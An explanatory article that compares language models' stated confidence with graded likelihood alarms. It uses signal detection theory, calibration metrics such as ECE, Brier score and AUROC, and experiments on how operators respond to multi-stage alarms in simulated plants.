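# Stated confidence in language models compared with graded likelihood alarms

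## What an alarm and a language model each report about uncertainty

A likelihood alarm is a warning device with more than one alert stage, each corresponding to a different chance that the event is real. A radar operator might see an amber light for a "possible hostile track" and a red one when the evidence is stronger. A binary alarm has a single threshold and either sounds or stays silent. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can include a similar-looking signal in its text. If an operator asks it about the same track, its answer might end with "I am 90% confident". That sentence is a stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence.

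The comparison matters in practice because US commanders can use Palantir's Maven targeting software with a language model to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). An operator who sees an amber alarm light and one who reads a model's "90%" both have to decide how much to rely on it. Engineers can count how often the amber light was right. The model generates the "90%" as text, and nothing in the way it produces text forces that number to match how often it is right.

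### Hits, false alarms and the value of an alert

The vocabulary for alarms comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for receivers that had to pick radio signals out of noise. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) sets out the standard version. The state of the world is called signal if the event of interest is present and noise if it is absent. The detector answers yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose 1,000 tracks cross a radar screen and 50 of them are hostile.

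| | Hostile track (signal) | Harmless track (noise) | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Alarm stays silent | 5 misses | 855 correct rejections | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and the false alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. The base rate, meaning how often the event occurs among all cases before any alert, is 5%. An operator who hears the alarm needs yet another number, the positive predictive value (PPV): the share of alerts that turn out to be real events. Here it is 45 out of 140, or 32%. So an alarm that handles nine tracks in ten correctly, hostile or harmless, is still wrong about two times in three when it sounds, because harmless tracks are so much more common. With *b* for the base rate:

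$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{hit rate} \times b}{\text{hit rate} \times b + \text{false alarm rate} \times (1-b)}$$

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave some participants an alarm of the same quality for a simulated factory inspection task. Half of the products were faulty, and the alarm had a PPV of 90%. The drop from 90% to 32% is due entirely to the lower base rate.

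What stays fixed between the factory and the radar screen is the sensitivity, written *d'*. Each case gives the detector some amount of evidence. The harmless cases form one bell curve along the evidence scale and the real events form another, further up, and the two overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

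where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For rates of 90% and 10% it comes to about 2.6. Wiczorek and Meyer also built a weaker alarm with a *d'* of 1.05, and its PPV in the same factory was 70%.

The threshold is a separate choice. It is the level of evidence at which the alarm goes off, and whoever designs the alarm can move it without making the detector any better or worse. Raise it in the radar example until the alarm catches 35 hostile tracks instead of 45, and the false alarms fall from 95 to about 20. The PPV doubles to 64%, while the misses triple from 5 to 15. (Keep both thresholds at once and the result is an alarm with two stages.)

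Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer call this the fail-safe approach and list it among the causes of the cry-wolf effect, in which operators stop responding to alarms. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* reports that 80–99% of alarms in clinical monitoring are false. It also says that a higher threshold alerts staff less often but later in a patient's decline.

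An alert with a low PPV can still be useful. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes a simulated warning system whose alarms for worsening nausea were right only 28.5% of the time. The base rate was 9.2%, so worsening was roughly three times as likely after an alarm as it was overall.

### Where a model's confidence can come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, often with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model produces the "90%" at the end of the operator's paragraph in the same way as the sentences before it.

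Besides using this stated confidence, one can estimate a model's uncertainty from its token probabilities or from sample agreement. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can combine them into a score for a whole answer. Sample agreement measures how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a most common answer that appears in 6 of 10 samples, for a score of 0.6.

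A model can have accurate token probabilities and an inaccurate stated confidence, or the reverse, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Studies that compare the two disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can change with the method of comparison, even for the same answers. An operator reading a paragraph from the model sees the stated confidence and any hedging in the prose, but normally can't see the token probabilities.

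### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever its source, a confidence score can be good in two quite separate ways. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not its numbers are accurate. (Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity.)

Ten answers are enough to show how the two differ. Suppose a model gets seven right and three wrong, and consider three ways it might have reported its confidence.

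| Confidence report | On the seven right answers | On the three wrong answers | Expected calibration error (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Squeezed | 100% | 99% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Spread | 85% | 35% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 1 |

The flat report is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader decide which three answers to check. The squeezed report, adapted from an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a reader who takes 99% at face value will believe three false answers.

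The last three columns hold the usual measures. In the formulas below, *p* is the confidence in an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

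$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The error depends on how the answers are binned. With ten equal bins, the spread report has an error of 0.21. With all ten answers in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the error is zero, even though the answers and confidence values are the same. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use ten equal-width bins in *Confidence Bench* and note that their results are sensitive to the choice.

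The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence each time can expect a score of 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

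The Brier score's weakness is that it mixes calibration with discrimination. Statisticians split it into three terms: calibration error, minus resolution (how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy), plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. For these ten answers the constant is 0.21. The flat report has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. The squeezed report scores 0.29 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.29. These totals are fairly close, and a reader couldn't tell from them alone that the flat report lacks resolution while the squeezed report is poorly calibrated.

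AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination only. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the confidence values are ranked, so subtracting 30 points from every value in the spread report would leave its AUROC at 1.

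Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider a ranking measure less useful for deployment because it does not show whether the numbers mean anything. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects that calibration error can favor the wrong model. In Cacioli's example, a model that reports 90% on every answer and is right 90% of the time scores better than one that reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong, although only the second model's confidence helps anyone pick out the mistakes.

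Much seems to depend on whether somebody can check the scores against cases with known answers. If so, recalibration can convert a raw score into an accurate probability. In the squeezed report, "99%" would become something close to zero. Recalibration can't help with the flat report, which contains nothing to convert. A lone operator with one paragraph and no record of past answers has only the number's face value to go on.

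### Two different events

The alarm and the model look like detectors that the same statistics can describe, but they detect different things. The amber light concerns whether this track is hostile, while the model's confidence concerns whether its own output is true.

Psychologists made this distinction for people long before anyone applied it to language models. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish type 1 detection, of objective states of the world, from type 2 detection, of whether one's own answers are correct. In type 2 detection, a hit is a correct answer given with high confidence, and a false alarm is a wrong answer given with high confidence.

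If the model's whole answer is "this track is hostile", the chance that the answer is true is the chance that the track is hostile. If the model instead answers, with 60% confidence, that the track is a particular type of enemy fighter, the remaining 40% might cover other enemy aircraft, airliners or a flock of birds, so the operator cannot tell from the 60% how likely the track is to be hostile. A paragraph-long answer is even harder to interpret, because it usually contains several separately checkable claims, and "I am 90% confident" does not specify which of them it covers.

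The base rates also differ. An alarm's base rate is the share of tracks that are hostile, which is low in most places. A model's is the share of its answers that are right, which depends on both the model and the questions and may well be high. A PPV of 75% is therefore excellent for an alarm where 5% of tracks are hostile, but poor for a model that is right 80% of the time overall, because its confident answers are right less often than its answers overall.

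Because of this difference, the sensitivities also cannot be compared directly. In a typical laboratory task, a person first decides between two options, which gives a type 1 *d'*, and then rates their confidence in that decision. Researchers can then compute meta-*d'*, the *d'* that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings, and compare it with the type 1 *d'*. This corrects for ability at the task, which limits how well people can judge their own answers. Fleming and Lau explain that someone who performs at chance cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because they got the right ones by luck.

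Servajean and Servajean apply this method to language models on two-way tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Cacioli argues that it fails for open questions, where the model always produces some answer and no trial corresponds to "signal absent". That seems right, and most questions people ask are open. An AUROC for a model's confidence and a *d'* for a radar alarm measure performance on different tasks.

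### Reading confidence values as stages

Graded alarms and language models can be compared by the value of a particular warning to the person who receives it. If we treat all the answers that a model labeled "90%" as one stage of a warning display, their accuracy is that stage's positive predictive value (PPV). If 200 answers carried that label and 150 of them were right, the stage has a PPV of 75%, even though its label is 90%. In these terms, good calibration means that every stage's label equals its PPV, and discrimination requires the PPV to differ from stage to stage.

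This is close to existing practice. Parasuraman and colleagues describe how researchers in signal detection have long taken graded responses such as "yes, sure" and "yes, not sure" and divided them into yes and no at each grade. Those cuts are cumulative, so a cut at 80% includes the 90% answers as well, whereas the PPV of a stage counts only the answers at that stage. Models also tend to use few values. Cacioli cites a finding by Dai that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers, which makes the scale in practice a display with three main stages.

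The PPV of a model's stated confidence, like that of an alarm, depends on the base rate, which here is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Suppose a model attaches "90%" to 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If it gets 80 of 100 easy questions right, it attaches "90%" to 48 right answers and 4 wrong ones, a PPV of 92%. If it gets 40 of 100 hard questions right, it attaches "90%" to 24 right answers and 12 wrong ones, a PPV of 67%. A PPV measured on one set of questions therefore holds only for questions of similar difficulty, and users of a general-purpose model decide what to ask.

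## How a likelihood alarm is built

Like the radar alarm, an alarm with a low threshold gives mostly false alerts when the event is rare. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes an imaginary air cargo scanner that flags 90 of 100 items with explosives and 500 of 10,000 harmless ones, so only 15% of the flagged items contain explosives. Thresholds may be set low for reasons besides safety. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* lists fear of legal liability among the reasons hospital alarms are highly sensitive.

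Operators sometimes silence such alarms. Cazares recalls that in 1987, someone on a US warship off Bahrain had switched off an audible radar warning because the beeping bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the system flashed a warning about an incoming Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

Instead of raising the low threshold and accepting more misses, a likelihood alarm keeps it and adds one or more above it.

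### Several thresholds on one detector

The idea grew out of work that treats an alarm and its operator as a single system, such as Sorkin and Woods's 1985 signal detection analysis. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, describe a system in which the alarm evaluates its evidence first, and the human then decides based on the alarm's output and their own observations. The sensitivity of the pair as a whole depends on the threshold of each and on how much their information overlaps, so the best threshold for an alarm working alone may be a poor one for the pair.

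Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in 1988. They wanted operators to know how likely an alert was to be real, and expected operators who could check alerts to act directly on the strong ones and spend their checking time on the weak ones. Their display had four stages, two of which split "no alert" into a more certain and a less certain all-clear. Most later designs split the alert side instead.

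The construction starts from the two overlapping bell curves of any alarm. Put the average harmless case at 0 on the evidence scale and the average real event at *d'*. A binary alarm cuts the scale once. A likelihood alarm cuts it several times, and each stage is the stretch between two neighboring thresholds. For a stage between thresholds *c*₁ and *c*₂, the share of real events that fall in it (*h*) and the share of harmless cases that do (*f*) are

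$$h = \Phi(c_2 - d') - \Phi(c_1 - d'), \qquad f = \Phi(c_2) - \Phi(c_1)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The highest stage has no upper threshold, so its first term in each formula is 1. The stage's PPV then follows from the same formula as a binary alarm's (a form of Bayes' rule), with *h* as the hit rate and *f* as the false alarm rate.

The extra thresholds preserve more of the detector's evidence without changing its sensitivity. A binary alarm shows the same red light for a case barely over the threshold and for one far beyond it.

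### A worked example with 100 containers

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, built alarms of both kinds for a simulated chemical plant. Participants had to decide which containers of product to repair, and 30 of every 100 were faulty. All the alarms had a *d'* of 1.7 and the same low first threshold, which produced 68 alerts per 100 containers. In the binary version, 29 of the 68 were true, a PPV of 43%. The four-stage version split the same 68 alerts into red, amber and yellow. The published PPVs imply these counts:

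| Stage | Containers | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Amber | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Yellow | 34 | 6 | 28 | 18% |
| Green (no alert) | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

On the evidence scale, the three thresholds lie at roughly −0.1, 1.0 and 1.8. The lowest is slightly below the average for sound containers, so more than half of them set off an alert. Because this threshold is so low, a container with a yellow light is less likely to be faulty than one picked at random (18% against 30%), though more likely than one with a green light.

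Participants lost two points for each wrong decision, whether they repaired a sound container or ignored a faulty one, so their performance depended only on how many errors they made. Someone who responds to every binary alert makes 39 unnecessary repairs and misses one fault, for a total of 40 errors. Someone who ignores the alarm completely makes 30 errors, so a person with no other information does best by ignoring it.

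With four stages, the best policy is to repair the red containers and leave the yellow and green ones alone. That gives 2 unnecessary repairs and 7 misses. The amber containers add 9 errors whether or not the operator repairs them, for a total of 18 errors.

However, an alarm can reach 18 errors without the fourth stage. Wiczorek and colleagues also built a three-stage alarm, which merged amber and yellow into one warning with 15 faults among 52 containers. Repairing only its red containers produces 2 + 15 + 1 = 18 errors. A binary alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber also produces 18 errors, with 11 unnecessary repairs and 7 misses. An operator who has only the alarm must turn every stage into "repair" or "leave", which amounts to choosing a single threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues themselves note that the benefit of their four-stage alarm may have come from a better-placed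 threshold.

The extra stages let the operator choose a threshold after the alarm is built. Suppose a missed fault costs three times as much as an unnecessary repair. Repairing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 25%. With four stages, the operator repairs after red and amber alerts, at a cost of 11 + 3 × 7 = 32. With three stages, the merged warning is right 29% of the time, so the operator should repair after every alert, at a cost of 39 + 3 × 1 = 42. That is no better than the binary alarm. A designer who knew the costs in advance could match the cost of 32 with one well-chosen threshold, but costs vary between plants and from day to day.

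### The same detector where events are rarer

A base rate of 30% is convenient for an experiment and far too high for most emergencies. Suppose the same four-stage alarm goes to a plant where 1% of containers are faulty, and nothing about the detector changes. It still shows a red light for 14 in 30 faulty containers and 2 in 70 sound ones. The ratio of those two shares, *h*/*f*, is the stage's likelihood ratio, which is about 16 for red. With *b* again for the base rate, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

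$$\text{odds after the alert} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

For the red stage at the new plant, this is 1/99 × 16.3 = 0.165, or a probability of 14%.

| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Share faulty at a 30% base rate | Share faulty at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16.3 | 88% | 14% |
| Amber | 2.3 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Yellow | 0.5 | 18% | 0.5% |
| Green | 0.08 | 3% | 0.08% |

Out of 10,000 containers, about 330 now get a red light, and 47 of those are faulty. The stages are still in the same order of fault likelihood, but they no longer mean the same thing for the operator. If a miss and an unnecessary repair cost the same, even a red container is no longer worth repairing. Repairing it is justified only if a miss costs more than six times as much as an unnecessary repair.

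Raising the red threshold is a poor remedy. The red light would need a threshold of about 4.45 on the evidence scale, instead of 1.8, to be right seven times in eight again, and it would then come on for only about 3 in every 1,000 faulty containers. Real evidence rarely follows a bell curve that far out, so the exact figure is unreliable. More generally, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

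Alarms in medical use show the same pattern. *Postimplementation Evaluation in Assisted Living Facilities of an eHealth Medical Device* describes a system that predicts emergency hospitalizations within 14 days. It gave alerts before 29 of 38 hospitalizations, and at 63 of the 1,751 check-ups that no hospitalization followed. These counts give an alert a likelihood ratio of about 21 (the paper reports 17.2), somewhat better than the red light's. But hospitalizations followed only 2% of check-ups, so just 29 of the 92 alerts (32%) were true. *Real-world Implementation of an eHealth System Based on Artificial Intelligence* covers emergency department visits by older people living at home, where the base rate was slightly below 2%. Alerts preceded 38 of 46 visits, but 367 of the 405 alerts were false.

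The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot missile defense system after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, which the board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, after classifying one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, and three crew members died. If we count each flight as one case, a "missile" classification would have needed a likelihood ratio above 4,000 to be right even half the time. The low base rate contributed to the problem, but the board also blames weak communication links and a friend-or-foe identification system that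 "performed very poorly". It says the data were often insufficient to determine the exact causes.

If only the base rate has changed, an engineer can recompute the PPV without a new trial. Cazares suggests measuring a detector's hit and false alarm rates cheaply on a test set in which half the items are threats, then calculating the PPV for the base rate expected in the field. This assumes that the two rates will be the same in the field, but they may differ because harmless items at a new site can look more like threats than those in the test.

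The calculation also requires countable harmless cases. Cazares gives the example of a system that scans a road for buried bombs. Its false alarms can be counted, but the number of places where it correctly stayed silent depends on whether we divide the road into meters or centimeters. Without a natural count of harmless cases, we can't calculate a meaningful false alarm rate, or a likelihood ratio to apply to another road. We have to calculate the PPV there by counting true and false alerts on that road.

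A stage's reliability therefore depends on both the detector and its environment, and someone has to measure it again when the environment changes. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* reports a pooled PPV of 36% for disease outbreak alerts, but the individual studies range from 6% to 95%. A health office that relied on the average could be badly wrong about its own system. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, recommends that researchers publish the numerator and denominator behind each predictive value, along with how they decided which alerts were true. Reporting "14 of 16" also shows readers that the 88% is based on only 16 red lights.

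### Combining a stage with other evidence

Operators often have something besides the alarm to go on, such as a gauge, a camera image or a phone call from the plant floor. The rule for combining it with an alarm stage extends the odds formula. The operator should act if

$$\frac{b}{1-b} \times L_{\text{stage}} \times L_{\text{own}} > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where *L* is the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and *C* is the extra cost of each kind of error compared with the right decision. Meyer and Kuchar state the equivalent rule as a threshold for the operator's own evidence, which should fall when the alarm sounds and rise when it is silent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) puts it more simply: the operator replaces the base rate with the probability of the event given the alarm's output. For a likelihood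 alarm, that probability is the PPV of the stage.

In the 100-container plant with equal costs, a red light means odds of 14 to 2 that the container is faulty. An operator should leave it alone only if their own evidence favors "sound" by more than 7 to 1. At amber the odds are even, so any evidence either way should decide the action. Before repairing, the operator needs evidence favoring a fault by almost 5 to 1 at yellow and by 31 to 1 at green.

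With the binary alarm, the operator would apply one standard, about 1.3 to 1 in favor of a fault, to all 68 alerts. That standard is much too demanding for the red containers and much too lax for the yellow ones. The binary alarm's silence is more informative than its alerts. An alert multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.7, whereas silence divides them by 13, because an alarm with such a low threshold hardly ever stays silent when there is a fault.

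Cazares's air cargo example shows the multiplication with a second scanner in place of the operator. The first scanner turns prior odds of 1 to 100 into 90 to 500. A slower, more expensive scanner then examines only the 590 flagged boxes, and flags 88 of the 90 with explosives and 20 of the 500 without. Its likelihood ratio is about 24, so the odds rise to 88 to 20, a PPV of 81%. The second scanner also misses two bombs, which raises the total missed from 10 to 12.

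The multiplication is exact here because Cazares counts the second scanner's errors among boxes that the first had already flagged. If the second scanner's error rates had come from ordinary cargo, the result could have been far too optimistic, because both scanners might mistake the same dense objects for explosives.

This kind of overlap also limits how good a human and an alarm can be together. If their evidence is independent, meaning that among cases of the same kind a misleading reading for one makes a misleading reading for the other no more likely, the highest joint sensitivity is

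$$d'_{\max} = \sqrt{d'^{\,2}_{\text{alarm}} + d'^{\,2}_{\text{human}}}$$

A human and an alarm with a *d'* of 1 each can together reach 1.41 if the human sees all of the alarm's evidence. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that with a binary alarm the pair can reach at most about 1.3, even at the ideal threshold. A graded display should fall between the two, since it passes on more of the evidence. That range is fairly small, though an alarm with a very low threshold would start below 1.3 and could gain more from extra stages.

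The gain is also small when either the human or the alarm is much better than the other. Meyer and Kuchar find that combining a human with a *d'* of 1 and a binary alarm with a *d'* of 2 gives a *d'* of only 2.06. These figures assume the operator gives the alarm exactly the right weight. In their model, too much trust in a weak alarm can make the pair worse than the human alone, and too little trust in a strong one can make it worse than the alarm alone.

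Meyer and Kuchar warn that their estimates are probably too high, because in practice a human and an alarm often receive correlated information. For two equally sensitive detectors whose evidence has correlation *r* among cases of the same kind, the upper bound becomes

$$d'_{\max} = d'\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

This gives 1.41 at *r* = 0, as before, 1.15 at *r* = 0.5, and 1 at *r* = 1, where the second detector adds nothing. An operator who looks at the same sensor trace that triggered the alarm, and finds it alarming too, has learned very little. If they multiply the two likelihood ratios, they count the same evidence twice and end up too confident.

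### Likelihood, urgency and severity

Many warning displays use several colors but are not likelihood alarms. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the US rule for alerts in airliner cockpits, ranks alerts by the "urgency of flightcrew awareness and response". In the Department of Transportation's (2013) summary of the definitions, a warning requires immediate awareness and response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and perhaps a later response. Garmin's *System Alert Messages*, from a manual for cockpit displays, colors these levels red, amber and white. None of the definitions includes the chance that the alert is false.

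An amber caution in a cockpit means that something needs attention now and may need action later, whereas an amber light on the container alarm means that there may be no problem, but if there is one, the participant has five seconds to act. A pilot who interpreted amber on a likelihood alarm as a cockpit caution would put off urgent decisions.

Severity is separate from likelihood and describes how bad the outcome will be if the event is real and nobody responds. It affects the decision rule only through the harm assigned to a miss. A yellow light with an 18% chance of being right can therefore deserve an immediate response if it concerns a toxic leak, while a red light with an 88% chance can wait if it concerns a mislabeled drum.

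Some displays mix likelihood with urgency. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) studied alerts about nearby air traffic whose levels reflected the distance between aircraft. A closer aircraft is more likely to be a real threat and leaves less time to avoid it, so the alert level cannot show which of the two has changed.

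The four-stage container alarm uses yellow and amber to distinguish an 18% chance of a fault from a 50% chance. But the European aviation regulator, EASA, holds that the two colors look too similar to have different meanings in cockpit alerts (*CRD to NPA 2009-12*, 2011).

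## How operators respond to graded alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the likelihood alarm in the same 1988 paper that proposed it. Their participants did a tracking task while a color-coded or spoken alarm helped them with a second task. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarm improved performance on the second task when tracking was difficult and did not affect tracking. Only four people took part, so the result is weak evidence. Bustamante (2005), in *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, found a benefit at low workload as well. The 30 students in that experiment responded to more of the true alarms, and distinguished true alarms from false ones better, with a graded alarm than with a binary one.

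### Acting on alarms that are often false

How people respond to an ordinary alarm that is often wrong helps explain why grades might be useful. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments on this with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while also doing sums to order chemicals. About six containers a minute passed a checkpoint, each with a green or red light, and the student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Only the light indicated whether a container was faulty. Students gained two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

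In every group the alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and flagged 40% of the sound ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed, which gave the five groups positive predictive values (PPVs) of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. In the second half of the experiment, students acted on about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 10% and on nearly all of them when it was 70% or 90%.

Many of the students acted on at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%, which researchers call extreme or all-or-nothing responding. When all the students' responses are averaged, they look like probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right at most half the time (a PPV of 50% or less), 16 ignored nearly every alarm, 3 acted on nearly all, and 16 acted on some and not others. Of the 21 students whose alarms had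 higher PPVs, 16 acted on nearly all of them.

All-or-nothing responding is the better strategy for someone who has no other information. If an alarm has a PPV of *p* and the operator acts on a share *q* of the alerts, the expected share of right decisions is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

The share of right decisions rises steadily with *q* if *p* is above one half and falls steadily if *p* is below it, so the best choice is to act on every alert or on none. At a PPV of 30%, ignoring all alerts gives 70% right decisions, while probability matching gives 58%. The students who mixed their responses tended to act more often than matching would suggest (on 66% of alarms at a PPV of 50%, for example). Manzey and colleagues think these students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and settled on a compromise.

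The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was partly good judgment, because ignoring an alarm with a PPV of 10% earned the most points and left more time for the sums. Ignoring such alarms becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

### What the extra stages changed

A likelihood alarm gives the operator some alerts that are worth acting on every time. Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in 2014 with 60 people in the same simulated plant. Their binary alarm had a PPV of 43%, and their three-stage alarm had a PPV of 88% for red alarms and 29% for warnings, as in the worked example with 100 containers.

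Half of the participants had only the alarm to guide them. In their summary of the experiment, Wiczorek and colleagues report that these people acted on about 70% of the binary alerts, compared with 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings. Overall, people with the graded alarm responded to fewer alerts than people with the binary one. The cry-wolf effect still occurred, but it shifted to the warnings, which people were usually right to ignore.

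People with the graded alarm also made fewer wrong decisions, completed more chemical orders and reported more trust in the system. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that a false warning damages trust less than a false alarm, because a warning means only that there might be a fault.

Wiczorek and colleagues then compared binary, three-stage and four-stage alarms in a study of 44 students. The students with four stages made significantly fewer wrong decisions in response to alerts than those with three, who made fewer than those with the binary alarm. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the groups.

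The response counts help explain this. The students had no other information, so within a stage they could only pick containers at random. Combining the counts with the number of faulty containers in each stage gives the errors to expect per 100 containers:

| Alarm | Alerts acted on | Unnecessary repairs | Missed faults | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 38 of 68 | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| Three-stage | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 10.5 | 12.5 | 23 |
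| Four-stage | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 10 | 19 |

With three stages, the students repaired far fewer sound containers because they ignored most of the yellow warnings. But half of the faulty containers also had yellow warnings, so most of those went unrepaired. With four stages, the students made very close to 18 errors, the fewest possible using only this alarm. The improvement would still disappoint a plant manager who worries mainly about missed faults.

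The students did not complete more chemical orders with graded alarms this time. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the group with binary alarms acted on about 55% of alerts, compared with 70% in the earlier experiment, so those students had more time for the second task.

### A stricter threshold in place of more stages

The four-stage group mostly repaired red and amber containers and left yellow ones alone, as if they had a binary alarm with a stricter threshold. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) therefore compared such a binary alarm with the other three, using 60 students in four groups. About two-thirds of the strict alarm's alerts were true, but it missed 7 of the 30 faulty containers, while the other alarms missed only one.

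The strict alarm nevertheless led to the fewest missed faults and the highest joint sensitivity, which Zirk and colleagues calculated from the containers that the human finally repaired. Its advantage over each of the other three alarms was statistically significant on both measures. The four-stage alarm gave a higher joint sensitivity than the ordinary binary alarm, but the three-stage alarm's was not significantly higher. The four groups did equally well at ordering chemicals.

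People with the four-stage alarm could have matched the strict alarm by repairing only the red and amber containers, but they responded less consistently. Everyone with the strict alarm repaired all the containers it flagged and no others, so they all had the same 7 misses and about 11 unnecessary repairs. Most people with the ordinary binary alarm, which had a PPV of 43%, acted on some alerts and ignored others. If they acted on 38 of 68 alerts, like the students in the 2014 experiment, they would miss 14 faults, including one that the alarm didn't flag and 13 that it flagged but they ignored.

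Joint sensitivity falls for the same reason. An operator with no other evidence can at best match the alarm's own *d'* of 1.7, and falls below that by treating identical alerts differently. Operators had no opportunity to do this with the strict alarm.

Many of the people with the four-stage alarm treated it as if it had fewer stages. Ten of the 14 ignored most yellow warnings, as if they were green, and half acted on nearly all amber warnings, as if they were red. The others acted on some warnings of the same color and ignored others, which kept the group's performance below that of the strict alarm.

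The conditions favored the strict alarm because participants could not check an alert and lost two points for either a missed fault or an unnecessary repair. If the penalty for a miss were much larger, operators with the four-stage alarm could also repair the yellow containers, but those with the strict alarm couldn't tell the yellow containers from the green ones.

Zirk and colleagues raise a more practical objection to their own result. They doubt that developers who could be held responsible for every missed event will build an alarm that misses more of them. They recommend the four-stage alarm as a compromise because it keeps the low first threshold and people still act on the strong alerts. They make an exception for medicine, where a patient's condition often worsens gradually and a stricter threshold might only delay the alarm. They also mention letting operators adjust the threshold,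 though few researchers have tested this.

### Checking an alert before acting

Operators who can check an alert have less reason to ignore it. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants could look at raw data before deciding, and this greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. Making the checks more effortful did not change this in the third experiment, but the workload from an additional task did affect the results in the fourth.

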